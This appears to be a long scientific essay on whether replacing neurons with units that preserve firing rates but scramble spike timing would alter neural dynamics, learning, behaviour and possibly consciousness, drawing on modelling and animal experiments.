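Every input fires at the same rate in all three rows. If scrambling removed a correlation of 0.001, the fluctuation-driven cell would lose half its spikes. The bottom row is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes the voltage moves in steps much smaller than the distance to threshold. At a correlation of 0.01, about eleven spikes tend to arrive together and make the voltage jump by more than 5 millivolts.

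More detailed models show effects of similar size. *State transitions through inhibitory interneurons in a cortical network model* reports that a correlation of 0.0025 raised the rate of a model cortical cell from 10 to 29.5 spikes per second, with no change in the mean input rate. Correlation affected a simpler model of the same cell type less. Some cortical cells also amplify coincident inputs through a slow calcium spike in the dendrites, the branches that receive input. In simulations in *Effects of Calcium Spikes in the Layer 5 Pyramidal Neuron*, strongly correlated input to the far dendrites made cells with this mechanism fire six to eight times a second, while a cell without it fired about once a second. At low correlations, the cells behaved much the same.

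These results matter only if real inputs are correlated. Brette points out that a correlation of about 1/N is enough to change a fluctuation-driven cell's rate, as the middle row of the table illustrates for N = 1,000. Experimenters usually treat correlations that small as zero, because measuring them takes very long recordings or very large populations. A report that cortical neurons are nearly uncorrelated therefore does not show that scrambling their spikes would be harmless. Indirect evidence also suggests that some synchrony exists. According to *Exact analysis of the subthreshold variability for conductance-based neuronal models*, model cells without synchronous input show realistic voltage fluctuations only if their synapses are near the upper limit of plausible strength. Synchrony could produce such fluctuations with weaker synapses, because ten moderate synapses active together have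 the same effect as one synapse ten times as strong.

Moreno and colleagues modelled an experiment in which neurons in the auditory cortex became more synchronous when a tone began, although their firing rates changed very little. The simulated receiving cell responded to the synchrony by firing faster, in less time than its membrane time constant. If the auditory neurons had been rate-only units with a long T, their output would have given the receiving cell little to respond to.

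### When scrambling has little effect

In the right-hand column of the table, increasing the variance elevenfold raises the rate by less than a fifth. A cell whose mean input is well above threshold fires regularly regardless of the fluctuations, so its output depends mainly on the total input. Moreno and colleagues likewise found that correlation had a much weaker effect on a strongly driven cell than on one where excitation and inhibition roughly balanced.

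Scrambling also matters little if the correlations are well below 1/N, or if they are too slow to affect the receiving cell's output. Moreno-Bote and colleagues separate the magnitude of a correlation from its timescale, which is roughly how far apart in time the related spikes fall. In their model, when the membrane time constant was 20 milliseconds, correlations with a timescale of 40 milliseconds had almost no effect on the output rate. A rate-only unit that keeps its spike counts preserves the long-run magnitude of a correlation but stretches its timescale towards T. It therefore does the most damage when the receiving cell's time constant is longer than the timescale of the original synchrony but much shorter than T.

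In the example with a correlation of 0.01, suppose that the surgeon replaces all 1,000 inputs with units that use the same windows. Before the replacement, the variance of the voltage was eleven times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. It falls to about 9.5 times that value with a T of 5 milliseconds, 4.2 times with 50 and 1.4 times with 500. Only the longest window comes close to removing the correlation's effect on this cell.

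Scrambling can raise the output rate as well as lower it. If 80 of the spikes in the first example arrive at once, they take the voltage far above threshold but cause only one output spike, whereas two volleys of 40, some time apart, cause two. Yim, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of correlated inputs to neurons*, found both effects when they jittered the input to a simulated cell with a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. Jitter usually reduced the output, slightly when excitation and inhibition varied independently and strongly when they varied together, because the spread-out inhibition cancelled more of the excitation. But when the excitation was very strongly correlated, jitter wider than the cell's recovery time could let the cell fire more than once per volley.

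### When firing rates form a closed level

A level of description is closed if its present states determine its later states, or their probabilities, without finer detail. Firing rates form a closed level only if each neuron's output rate depends on its input rates and on nothing else about the spikes.

Brette expresses this condition with three functions. S takes the spike trains entering a neuron to the spike train that leaves it, R takes spike trains to their rates, and f takes input rates to an output rate. A model in terms of rates can replace the model in terms of spikes if, for every set of input trains x,

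R(S(x)) = f(R(x))

Applying f to the input rates must give the same output rate as feeding the spikes to the cell and measuring its firing rate. The 40-input example violates this condition. The volley and the evenly spread spikes have the same rates over 100 milliseconds, so f must give them the same output, but only the volley makes the cell fire.

Closure could still hold in some networks, since a brain might never produce such volleys, or their effects might average out. *A Balanced Memory Network* describes a spiking model in which the other neurons' rates alone determine how each neuron's firing rate changes over time. Theorists who derive such models usually assume conditions that keep the neurons nearly independent. Brette lists two common ones, a large amount of noise private to each neuron and sparse random connections, and argues that neither is true of real cortex, where individual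 neurons have little noise of their own and connections are often dense and clustered. In simulations, the rate equations fail as the connections become denser.

Brette also considers networks in which inhibition closely follows excitation and cancels most of the correlation. The average correlation in such networks is about 1/N, but individual pairs have positive or negative correlations of about 1/√N, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. He concludes that spikes cannot in general be reduced to rates. The argument is convincing against a universal reduction, but it doesn't establish how large the errors would be in a particular circuit.

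In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give a general theory of closed levels. They call a coarse level informationally closed if knowing the fine details would not help predict its future once its own past is known. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of causal closure, in which every difference that matters to the coarse level's future is visible at that level. They also connect closure with lumpability, which concerns ways of grouping the states of a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. A grouping is strongly lumpable if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to any other given group. It is weakly lumpable if the grouped process behaves as though this were true only from certain starting conditions.

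Suppose that, in a healthy brain, a group of neurons always fires in volleys when its rate is ten spikes per second. An observer could then predict the receiving cell's rate from the group's rate, and rates would appear to form a closed level. But the prediction would work only because that rate always came with the same pattern of timing. Rate-only units would keep the rate and change the timing, so the prediction would fail. Rosas and colleagues note that weak lumpability can break down when a system leaves its usual distribution of states, while strong lumpability cannot. Evidence that rates predict rates in an intact brain therefore doesn't show that they would still do so after the surgeon had scrambled the spikes.

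There may be closed levels between individual spikes and single rates. *Self-consistent moment dynamics for networks of spiking neurons* (2025) derives compact equations for a uniform population of model neurons by tracking its firing rate and properties of its voltage distribution, such as the mean. *Finite-state Markovian surrogates for long-time neuronal state distributions and firing rates* (2025) estimates mean rates from a simplified description and suggests improving it by adding covariances, including those between excitatory and inhibitory input. These would distinguish a fluctuation that arrives when a cell is close to firing from the same fluctuation when the cell is far from firing. Rate-only units are not designed to preserve such covariances, so installing them might change a brain's behaviour at an intermediate level even if that level was closed in the original brain.

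### How rates drift through a network

Where input rates alone do not determine output rates, errors in timing become errors in rate. Suppose the surgeon replaces the fluctuation-driven cell in the table, whose inputs originally had a correlation of 0.001, with a local unit of the more generous design, which responds to the actual incoming spikes. If the surgeon has already replaced those inputs with units that have a long T, the new unit will correctly compute a rate of about 8 spikes per second, whereas the neuron in the intact brain fired at 17. The new unit's targets then receive too few spikes, and those spikes are badly timed.

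Small errors in rate can also grow from one neuron to the next. If the 1,000 inputs in the example fired four times a second instead of five, the mean voltage would drop by another 5 millivolts and the fluctuation-driven cell would almost never fire. This example holds inhibition fixed. In a brain, inhibitory neurons that received less excitation would fire less too, which could partly offset the loss or more than offset it. The overall effect depends on the wiring. *How pattern formation in ring networks of excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons* describes simulations in which stronger correlations lowered firing rates in networks connected in a ring and raised them in otherwise equivalent random networks. The single-cell results alone are therefore not enough to predict whether a brain of local units would become too quiet or too active.

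The cruder local unit, which responds only to the rates of its inputs, could sometimes avoid the drift because it would not respond to its actual input as the original neuron would have. If the surgeon set its rule from recordings of the intact brain, and input rates reliably predicted output rates in those recordings, the unit would keep producing the usual output even after the volleys had disappeared.

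Drift would be hard to notice at first, because replacing one of 1,000 inputs affects only 0.2 per cent of the pairs among them. Once the surgeon has replaced half the inputs, only a quarter of the pairs still consist of two original neurons. If we treat all other pairs as uncorrelated, the input variance in the row with a correlation of 0.01 is then 3.5 times the uncorrelated value instead of eleven times, and the cell fires about 26 spikes per second instead of 49. After the last replacement, it fires about 8 spikes per second.

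Yoked units copy the intact brain's rates, so their rates do not drift, but the neurons that the surgeon has not yet replaced still receive scrambled spikes. In the example just given, an original cell with 500 yoked inputs would also fire about 26 times a second, even if all its inputs had the right rates. A series with yoked units therefore begins and ends with correct rates throughout the brain (apart from any errors in the model that supplies them), but midway through, many neurons can fire at the wrong rates. With local units, the errors can persist to the end.

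### Effects on learning

Even if every rate stayed correct for the moment, scrambling could change how the brain learns. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and in the standard model of spike-timing-dependent plasticity the change depends on which of two neurons fires first. If the sending neuron fires Δt milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by

A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊)

If it fires Δt milliseconds after, the synapse weakens by

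A₋ exp(−Δt/τ₋)

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, while τ₊ and τ₋ set how fast the effect fades as the spikes get further apart.

With the illustrative values A₊ = 1 per cent, τ₊ = 17 milliseconds, A₋ = 0.5 per cent and τ₋ = 34 milliseconds, each pairing strengthens the synapse by about 0.56 per cent if the sending neuron always fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one. If the spikes instead fall in random order, with every interval up to 50 milliseconds either way equally likely, strengthening and weakening nearly cancel and the average change is about +0.03 per cent. If the changes add, 100 pairings strengthen the synapse by about 56 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second, with the same number of spikes in both.

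Scrambling only the sending neuron's spikes, within windows of length T, gives intermediate results. When T is 5 milliseconds, the average stays at about 0.56 per cent because the lead is always between 5 and 15 milliseconds. When T is 50 milliseconds, the average falls to about 0.15 per cent. A brain with such units might therefore behave normally at first but learn differently from the same experiences. Units that did the neurons' whole job would also have to adjust how they respond to their own inputs, so the surgeon would have to give them a rule for doing so.

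The evidence for this kind of plasticity comes largely from slices of brain tissue, where experimenters paired one sending neuron with one receiving neuron and found that timing differences of milliseconds affected the synapse. In a living brain, thousands of other neurons are active at once. Spivak, Someck and colleagues (2024), in *Wired together, change together*, tested whether timing still mattered there. They recorded from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, in freely moving mice. When their equipment detected a spike in a chosen excitatory cell, it waited about 3 milliseconds, then used a 30-millisecond pulse of light to make nearby inhibitory cells fire. They continued this for about an hour and compared how effectively the excitatory cells drove the inhibitory ones before and afterwards, in 1,026 connected pairs from four mice.

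Some connections became stronger and others weaker, with no consistent direction overall, but the changes were larger than in pairs that received no light. Spivak and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether the connections onto each inhibitory cell would strengthen or weaken, using the spike patterns during stimulation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75 when given only the millisecond timing and 0.51 when given only how often the cells fired within 10 milliseconds of each other. Using changes in the inhibitory cells' general excitability gave a score of 0.73, and combining them with timing raised it to 0.80.

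This is good evidence that millisecond timing affects connections in a living brain, at least for this type of synapse, but it does not support the simple two-neuron rule. The spike timing of a single pair predicted the change in that pair's connection barely better than chance (0.51). The timing of the other excitatory cells connected to the same inhibitory cell predicted it better (0.67), and connections onto the same cell tended to change together. If that is how these synapses work, a rate-only unit could affect how connections between other neurons change during learning, including neurons the surgeon had not replaced.

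*Optogenetic inhibition-mediated activity-dependent modification of CA1 pyramidal-interneuron connections during behavior* also used light to change this circuit's activity in behaving animals. But the light altered the firing rates of many connected pairs, so the results are harder to attribute to timing.

Some learning may not depend on millisecond timing. Spivak and colleagues discuss a form of plasticity in which a voltage change lasting seconds in a single hippocampal cell alters its inputs, so that the cell begins to respond to a particular place. Scrambling with a T of 50 milliseconds would hardly affect a process that simply summed activity over seconds. But they suspect that this plasticity also requires precise patterns between the sending and receiving cells, though no one had yet recorded spikes from both groups simultaneously while it occurred.

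## Experiments on whether behaviour depends on spike timing

Scrambling spike timing can alter how other neurons fire and how synapses change, but a brain might tolerate many such errors before behaviour is affected. Only experiments on behaving animals can settle whether it does. Nobody has replaced neurons with units that preserve only firing rates, so the evidence comes from experiments that used light, electric current or drugs to change when neurons fire.

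### Disturbing timing while holding rates steady

The experiments most like the thought experiment use optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons genes for light-sensitive proteins and control the cells with flashes of light. A single protein lets light either add spikes or remove them, but not both, so changing the pattern of firing usually changes the rate too.

Han and Boyden (2007), in *Multiple-Color Optical Activation, Silencing, and Desynchronization of Neural Activity*, put two light-sensitive proteins into the same cell. Blue light acts on one and raises the cell's voltage, while yellow light acts on the other and lowers it. They repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into cultured neurons from the rat hippocampus, which made each neuron fire at nearly the same moments every time. On some runs they added a random sequence of blue and yellow flashes, each lasting 10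 milliseconds. Some spikes disappeared, new ones appeared, and others came early or late. The average firing rate of the seven neurons did not measurably change, but the correlation at zero delay between a run with flashes and a run without them was 37 per cent smaller than between two runs without them.

The scrambling was partial, and the conditions made it easy to hold the rate steady. Drugs blocked synaptic transmission, so the altered spikes could not travel round a network and change the neurons' own input. That feedback can make the rates of local units drift. Seven neurons are also too few to rule out a small change in rate.

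The flashes might also synchronise neurons in a way that rate-only units would not. Han and Boyden used a fixed sequence of flashes, and the new spike times were still reliable from one run to the next. If an experimenter shone such a sequence on thousands of neurons in a living brain, it would excite and inhibit all of them at the same moments.

*Informational lesions* (2010) describes an improved version of the tool, a single gene that encodes both proteins so that each cell makes them in proportion. A cell with too much of the blue-sensitive protein would gain more spikes than it lost, and too much of the other protein would have the opposite effect. The average rate over many cells could then look right even though most of the individual rates were wrong. Unlike an ordinary lesion, which destroys tissue, this method is meant to destroy only the information in spike timing. The paper evaluates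 the tool and leaves its use on behaviour to later experiments.

In *Balanced bidirectional optogenetics reveals the causal impact of cortical temporal dynamics*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2024) used light to both excite and suppress neurons in the cortex, altering the temporal structure of activity while limiting the effect on mean activity. Animals performed substantially worse on a sensory perception task under this stimulation. The researchers conclude that the cortex's own temporal dynamics are causally required for perception and behaviour.

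This is the best direct evidence that scrambling would change behaviour, though "required" seems a little strong for a reduction in performance. The method reduces changes in mean activity but does not eliminate them, so the remaining rate changes could explain part of the drop. A control with the same rate changes but undisturbed timing would show how much of the drop they explain. The concern about shared pushes and pulls also applies here, since light that reaches many cells at once may impose a new rhythm on them as well as disrupt their existing one.

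The animals might also have been distracted. *Optoception* (2022) describes mice that learned to use optogenetic stimulation as a cue for solving a task, whichever cell type or brain region the light affected, including the prefrontal cortex, the nucleus accumbens and the thalamic reticular nucleus. If a mouse can feel the stimulation, its performance may suffer even if the disturbed spikes carried no information it needed for the task. None of these doubts makes the result unlikely, and each would apply to most optogenetic experiments, but together they leave it uncertain how much of the drop came from the loss of timing alone.

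### Experiments in which the number of spikes was enough

Histed and Maunsell (2014), in *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, found no sign that synchrony helped mice detect added spikes in the visual cortex. They trained the mice to report when light activated excitatory neurons there, using pulses that lasted from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds. The mice detected short, intense pulses no more easily than long, weak ones with the same total light, which suggests that the rest of the brain did not respond more strongly to synchronous spikes. Performance depended on the total number of added spikes, and arranging the pulses into trains at various rhythms made no difference.

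The light raised firing rates by an average of only 1.1 spikes per second over 100 milliseconds, so about one neuron in nine fired an extra spike. Histed and Maunsell attribute the result to noise in the receiving neurons. A cell whose voltage constantly fluctuates is sometimes close to threshold and sometimes far from it, so a weak extra input raises its chance of firing by roughly the same amount whenever it arrives. Across a large population, each added spike therefore has about the same effect. This explanation is plausible for weak signals, but it would not hold for a volley strong enough to make most of its targets fire.

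Cone, Bade and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Mice preferentially use increases in cerebral cortex spiking to detect changes in visual stimuli*. They raised or lowered activity in the visual cortex while mice tried to detect a change in an image. Adding spikes improved detection and removing them impaired it, even in the same population of neurons. The mice relied on spike counts accumulated over time rather than on momentary changes in firing.

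In both experiments, the researchers varied the activity they added to or removed from a working cortex, but did not scramble the timing of the spikes already there. A mouse can report that something happened by counting spikes, and such a task gives it little reason to use anything else. The results therefore show that a count is enough for simple detection, but not that the visual cortex could do its normal work if its own spikes were mistimed.

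Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, trained mice to distinguish patterns of light projected onto their auditory cortex. They designed two pairs of patterns that differed in timing but hardly at all in each neuron's average rate, so only timing could help the mice tell them apart. In one pair, a single spot flickered for 600 milliseconds at either about 15 or about 4 flashes a second, with flash lengths chosen to make the spike counts nearly equal. In the other pair, two spots lit up one after the other, either A then B or B then A. The mice had to lick after one pattern and hold back after the other.

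Bagur and colleagues checked that the cortex contained the information. They recorded 344 neurons and used a computer program to identify which pattern had caused the activity. Given the spikes in 10-millisecond steps, the program performed well on every pair. Given only the average rates, it could barely distinguish the two flickers and could not distinguish the two orders.

The mice reached 70 per cent accuracy after an average of 69 trials when the average rates differed, and after about 700 when the location differed, with wide variation between animals. When only the timing differed, none had learned the task after 2,500 trials. Some continued for up to 6,000 trials, by which point two of seven mice had reached about 60 per cent accuracy on the order task, but none had learned to distinguish the flickers.

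This careful experiment counts against the idea that the brain can read any timing pattern that a researcher can read, but it tested slow patterns. The slower flicker alternated between about 150 milliseconds of light and 100 of darkness. A rate-only unit with a rate window T of 50 milliseconds would largely preserve that pattern, and only a unit with a T of several hundred milliseconds would erase it. The experiment also excluded the main route by which synchrony would be expected to matter. Neurons in the same circuit that are active together influence one another and can turn a difference in timing into a difference in which neurons fire, so Bagur and colleagues deliberately started the two spots 250 milliseconds apart.

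Mice can nevertheless learn to distinguish sounds that differ only in timing, such as a rising tone and the same tone reversed. To find out how, Bagur and colleagues compared responses to 140 sounds at successive stages of the auditory system. Before the cortex, a sound and its reverse produced very similar average firing rates across the population, with correlations above 0.9 for tones sweeping up or down. In the cortex the correlation was 0.74, because many neurons there responded to only one direction. The auditory system thus converts timing into a pattern of firing rates, which the parts of the brain that make decisions can use.

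The surgeon may do little harm by scrambling spike timing downstream of the conversion, because the information is by then in the rates, but scrambling upstream of it, with a long enough T, destroys the information before the brain can convert it. Touch seems to work in a partly similar way. *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* reports that some neurons at the first cortical stage follow vibrations of up to 800 cycles per second, and that fewer neurons carry information about texture in their spike timing at each of the next two stages. But the neurons that did carry it had about the same temporal resolution at the last stage as at the first, so the conversion was incomplete.

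Many optogenetic experiments have found fairly normal behaviour under crude stimulation that should have overwhelmed any delicate pattern of spikes. *Optogenetics, physiology, and emotions* (2013) offers three explanations. Firing rates may matter more than spike patterns. The stimulated cells may only permit a behaviour, so that their exact pattern is irrelevant. Or the natural patterns may survive alongside the added activity. If the second or third explanation is right, we could not infer from normal behaviour what happens when the patterns that other cells depend on are gone.

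### How small a timing difference can an animal use?

Rats can use timing differences much smaller than the ones the mice failed to use. Yang, DeWeese and Otazu (2008), in *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*, implanted pairs of electrodes in the auditory cortex of rats and stimulated the neurons there directly. The rats learned to base decisions on timing differences as short as 3 milliseconds.

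Yang and Zador (2012), in *Differences in sensitivity to neural timing among cortical areas*, extended the method to other areas. Rats received pairs of electrical pulses and chose between two responses. Because the current entered the cortex directly, differences between areas could not come from the eyes, ears or whiskers. The smallest timing difference the rats could use was 1 millisecond in the barrel cortex, which processes signals from the whiskers, and 15 milliseconds in the visual cortex. Yang and Zador (2010) had reported at a conference that rats could not resolve 5 milliseconds in the visual cortex, so the limit there lies between 5 and 15 milliseconds.

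These limits allow a rough prediction for rate-only units. Suppose that a task depends on which of two cortical sites fired first, and that a surgeon has replaced the neurons at both sites with units that redraw their spikes within the same windows. If the two spikes fall into one window, the redrawing erases their order. The order survives only if a boundary between windows happens to fall between them. For spikes that are d milliseconds apart, with d no longer than T, this has a probability of d/T, and the best possible accuracy is

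50% + 50% × d/T

| Difference in timing | T = 5 ms | T = 50 ms | T = 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms (limit in barrel cortex) | 60% | 51% | 50.1% |
| 3 ms (limit in auditory cortex) | 80% | 53% | 50.3% |
| 15 ms (limit in visual cortex) | 100% | 65% | 51.5% |

With a T of 50 milliseconds, a rat that could use a 3-millisecond difference before the operation would be close to guessing afterwards. Pooling many neurons at each site would not help, because all their spikes would be redrawn within the same window. Pooling could help if each unit's windows began at a different moment, because the average time of many scrambled spikes would then still follow the average time of the originals. About 90 neurons at each site would let an ideal observer judge a 3-millisecond difference correctly 84 per cent of the time. A real neuron that retains the effect of its inputs for only 10 or 20 milliseconds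 could not compute such an average directly.

The paired-pulse experiments show that rats can use small timing differences when a reward depends on them, but not that rats normally do so. The rats may also not have detected the order of the pulses directly. Two pulses a few milliseconds apart are well within the range in which neighbouring neurons influence one another, so the auditory cortex may have converted the difference in timing into a difference in firing rates, which the rest of the brain then used. Even then, scrambling the spikes before the conversion would ruin it, because it starts from spike times.

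Experience also affected how finely rats could use spike timing. After Yang and Zador clipped rats' whiskers, the rats were at first worse at using fine timing in the barrel cortex, but training partly restored this ability.

Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, made single neurons in the touch cortex of rats fire in different patterns and tested whether the rats could report the stimulation. When the neuron was an ordinary excitatory one, the rats detected irregular spike trains more easily than regular ones, and lower frequencies more easily than higher ones. Fast-spiking neurons, which are probably inhibitory, had a larger effect, and for them only the irregularity mattered.

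An ideal-observer analysis suggested that the rats were adding up activity over a few hundred milliseconds or more. The pattern of spikes within that time still affected their behaviour, so a rate with a long T would not fully account for it. The result also implies that a rate-only unit could affect the rat more than the regular neuron it replaces, because jittering makes the firing less regular.

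### Hearing, smell and muscle control

In some systems, spike timing is itself the signal, most clearly in finding the direction of a sound. A sound reaches the far ear at most about 0.7 milliseconds after the near one, because it travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond and has at most about 23 centimetres further to go. Listeners can notice differences of around 10 microseconds in this delay. Neurons in the brainstem compare when spikes arrive from the two sides.

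A T of 5 milliseconds is seven times the largest delay the head can produce. If such units replaced the neurons that carry signals from the ears to the brainstem, the comparison of arrival times would fail immediately. The listener might still locate high-pitched sounds, because the head blocks them and makes them quieter at the far ear, and firing rates can preserve that difference in loudness. But the listener could not tell where low-pitched sounds came from. An examiner could detect this in a few minutes by playing low tones through headphones, equally loud in both ears, and varying only the delay between the ears.

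Timing affects what people hear as well as where they hear it. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct millisecond-scale click-train patterns evoke discriminable behavioral and neural responses*, played pairs of 200-millisecond sounds to 24 people and asked whether the two were the same. Each sound consisted of 51 clicks, on average 4 milliseconds apart, too close together to be heard separately. When one sound had evenly spaced clicks and the other had gaps that grew from 2 to 6 milliseconds, participants answered correctly 97 per cent of the time. When the evenly spaced clicks were paired with clicks whose gaps varied at random by up to a tenth, participants usually judged the two sounds identical and were correct only 35 per cent of the time.

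Listeners could tell some of the easy pairs apart without fine timing. If the gaps grow steadily from 2 to 6 milliseconds, about 19 clicks fall in the first 50 milliseconds and about 9 in the last 50, so a count over 50 milliseconds would detect the difference. A better test of fine timing is the pair in which gaps varied at random by up to 60 per cent in one sound and by exactly 10 per cent up or down in the other. Counts over 50 milliseconds would differ much less for this pair, and people still scored 92 per cent. However, Zhai and colleagues varied the timing of sounds, and the ear can turn part of a timing difference into a difference in which nerve fibres respond. In their model of the ear, the sounds differed in this way as well.

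In the smell system, researchers have directly observed spike timing being converted into firing rates. In the experiments for *Olfactory cortical neurons read out a relative time code*, they used light to activate two places in the olfactory bulb of mice, the brain's first station for smell, and varied the delay between them. The overall firing rates of neurons in the piriform cortex, which receives the bulb's output, changed with the delay, most of all in its rear part. Firing rates in the bulb itself rarely did. If rate-only units replaced the bulb's output neurons, cells in the piriform cortex could therefore fire at the wrong rates even though every replacement fired at the right one. The experiment measured neurons and not behaviour, so it does not show whether a mouse would mistake one smell for another.

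In *Impaired odour discrimination on desynchronization of odour-encoding neural assemblies*, Stopfer, Bhagavan and colleagues (1997) gave honeybees picrotoxin, a drug that blocks certain inhibitory receptors and abolishes the synchronised rhythm that smells produce in their brains. The bees could still learn to distinguish smells from very different molecules, but they had trouble with similar ones. Blocking inhibition may change more than synchrony, so the drug is a less precise test than replacing neurons with rate-only units. Still, the selective failure fits the idea that firing rates carry the rough identity of a smell and spike timing refines it.

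Spike timing also matters in motor neurons. Each one drives its own group of muscle fibres, and the force depends on how its spikes are spaced, because a second twitch adds to the first only if the fibres have not yet relaxed. In *Motor control by precisely timed spike patterns*, Srivastava, Holmes and colleagues (2017) recorded from the breathing muscles of Bengalese finches and stimulated those muscles with different patterns. Even when the number of spikes was the same, millisecond differences in their spacing changed the breathing that followed.

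The effects of scrambling should appear early in all of these systems, and earliest in sound localisation and muscle control. Both tolerate only small errors, and little later processing could correct them. A muscle responds before the incoming spikes could be averaged into a rate. People also use these abilities all day, so there would be many chances for something to go wrong.

### Who could detect the change

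Whether scrambling "changes behaviour" depends partly on who is looking and for how long. An outside observer can compare performance before and after, as Quintana and colleagues did, and as Stopfer and colleagues did with bees. Such a comparison can reveal a change that the subject hasn't noticed. Someone whose accuracy in locating sounds had dropped from 95 to 85 per cent might be unaware of it, as people often are of a slow loss of hearing.

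The subject may also detect the change and report it. Mice in *Optoception* learned, through rewards for right answers, to report that their brains were being stimulated, and Doron and colleagues' rats learned in the same way to report the activity of a single neuron. In both cases the stimulation changed more than timing, so the findings don't establish that an animal could report a change in timing alone. Yang and colleagues' rats could use a 3-millisecond difference, which comes closer, but the researchers created that difference anew on each trial. A patient undergoing a series of replacements would have to compare the present with a memory of how things were before the operation, and would have to retrieve that memory with the altered brain.

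A patient's report is behaviour, so if scrambling led the patient to say that voices sounded strange, their behavioural dispositions would have changed, even if every other test came out normal.

Some behavioural differences might appear only through later learning, because spike timing affects how synapses change. A test on the first day would not reveal, for example, that the patient now learned a new language more slowly. That slower learning would still count as a difference in dispositions on the day of the operation, because dispositions include what a system would do after any course of training. An initially obvious deficit may also shrink with practice, as it did in the rats with clipped whiskers.

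### What a null result can rule out

An experiment that uses a single task can miss an effect of spike timing. Stopfer and colleagues would have found no effect if they had tested the bees only on very different smells, and they might have concluded that synchrony was useless. Behavioural dispositions include what an animal would do in every circumstance, and an experiment tests only a few of these, usually easy ones that the animal can learn and that give clear scores. Histed and Maunsell's result is therefore strong evidence about how mice detect a weak signal in the visual cortex, but it is only weak evidence about their other abilities.

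Even within one task, small effects are hard to detect. Suppose a patient answers correctly 80 per cent of the time before the operation. The table gives the number of trials needed in each period, before and after the operation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

| Accuracy after the operation | Trials needed before and again after |
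|---|---|
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,100 |
| 78% | about 6,500 |
| 79% | about 26,000 |

The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many. With 100 trials before and 100 after, chance alone would typically make the two scores differ by 5 or 6 percentage points, so a real drop of 2 points could not be detected reliably. But if accuracy in judging the direction of low tones fell from 95 to 55 per cent, about 20 trials before and 20 after would usually be enough.

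A perfect score also can't rule out rare failures. Someone who makes no mistakes in 300 trials could still have an error rate of up to about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal a failure that occurs only in circumstances the trials don't include.

### One neuron, one area or the whole brain

Replacing a single cortical neuron with a rate-only unit would probably make no detectable difference, since each receiving cell has so many other inputs. Doron and colleagues' experiments on rats show that one neuron can affect behaviour, so the patient's dispositions need not stay exactly the same. But suppose the replacement lowered accuracy on some task from 80 to 79.9 per cent. Detecting this would require about 2.5 million trials before the operation and as many after it, which would take more than nine months at one trial every five seconds without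 a break. The brain is noisy, so its dispositions are probabilistic anyway, and ordinary day-to-day variation would hide such a small shift. A motor neuron might be an exception, because no other neuron drives its muscle fibres.

Whether replacing a whole area would change behaviour depends on the area and on T. In the visual cortex, rats failed to use a timing difference of at least 5 milliseconds, so replacing the area with units whose T is 5 milliseconds might leave a rat's performance on many tasks unchanged. The same units would blur differences that rats can use in the barrel cortex, and would be disastrous in the first stages of hearing. With a T of 50 milliseconds, some loss is likely in most sensory areas, and the result of Quintana and colleagues gives reason to expect that performance would suffer on ordinary perceptual tasks as well as on tasks designed to require fine timing.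 All of these experiments left the rest of the brain intact, and it may have compensated for part of the damage.

No one has scrambled the spikes of a whole brain, but the separate findings make it very unlikely that behaviour would stay the same with a T of 50 milliseconds or more. The patient would be unable to tell where low sounds came from and would move badly, and the errors in firing rates that local units pass on to one another would add to the damage. A surgeon would have the best chance of preserving behaviour by sparing the early stages of hearing and touch and the motor neurons, and using a T of a few milliseconds in the rest of the brain. Yoked units would prevent the drift in rates but not the problems at the muscles, because the spikes would arrive there at the wrong intervals even if every motor neuron's replacement fired at exactly the right rate. The patient's breathing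 and speech might be among the first things to change.

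## Why spike timing might matter to consciousness

Chalmers ties experience to the organisation that determines how a system is disposed to behave. Several theories of consciousness tie it instead to properties such as synchrony or causal integration. On those theories, scrambling spike timing while preserving firing rates could change a patient's experience, whether or not it changed their behaviour.

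Spike timing can have two roles in such a theory. It may be a constituent of consciousness, so that having an experience partly consists in neurons firing in a certain temporal relation. Or it may be a means by which the brain brings about whatever consciousness does consist in. A replacement may lose the timing but get the same result another way, as the cruder local unit does when it keeps firing at the usual rate without the usual volleys. This could make up for the loss only if timing is a means.

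### Synchrony theories

When someone watches a friend talk, neurons in one visual area respond to the motion of the face, neurons in another to its colour, and neurons in the auditory cortex to the voice. No known area responds to everything at once. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) asked how these scattered neurons come to act as a unit, a question known as the binding problem. Inherited or well-practised connections can handle familiar combinations of features, but a new combination needs a temporary link between neurons that may not be strongly connected.

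Crick and Koch suggested that attention selects an object and makes the neurons responding to it fire together in a rhythm of about 40 Hz (in practice 35 to 75 Hz), and that this synchronised activity puts the object into working memory, which lasts for seconds. They drew on recordings from the visual cortex of cats, in which two neurons 7 millimetres apart fired in more closely matched rhythms when one long bar crossed the cat's view than when two shorter bars did. Most of the cats in such experiments were lightly anaesthetised, so the recordings connect synchrony with objects more clearly than with awareness.

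Crick and Koch's proposal involves almost exactly the comparison between a neuron and a rate-only unit. They expected 40 Hz oscillations to have more effect than "the same amount of random firing", because spikes that arrive together add up and the rhythm may set off resonances elsewhere. They held that the oscillations join existing information into one percept but carry no other information. Redrawing spikes within 50-millisecond windows leaves at most about 2 per cent of a neuron's locking to any rhythm between 35 and 75 Hz. With 5-millisecond windows, about 60 to 90 per cent remains.

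The patient with a T of 50 milliseconds might still have some experience, even if the proposal is right. Crick and Koch also suggested, very tentatively, that there is a "fleeting awareness" that lasts a fraction of a second, takes in much of the scene and needs no temporary binding. The patient might still be briefly aware of colours, movements and sounds without perceiving them as belonging to a friend.

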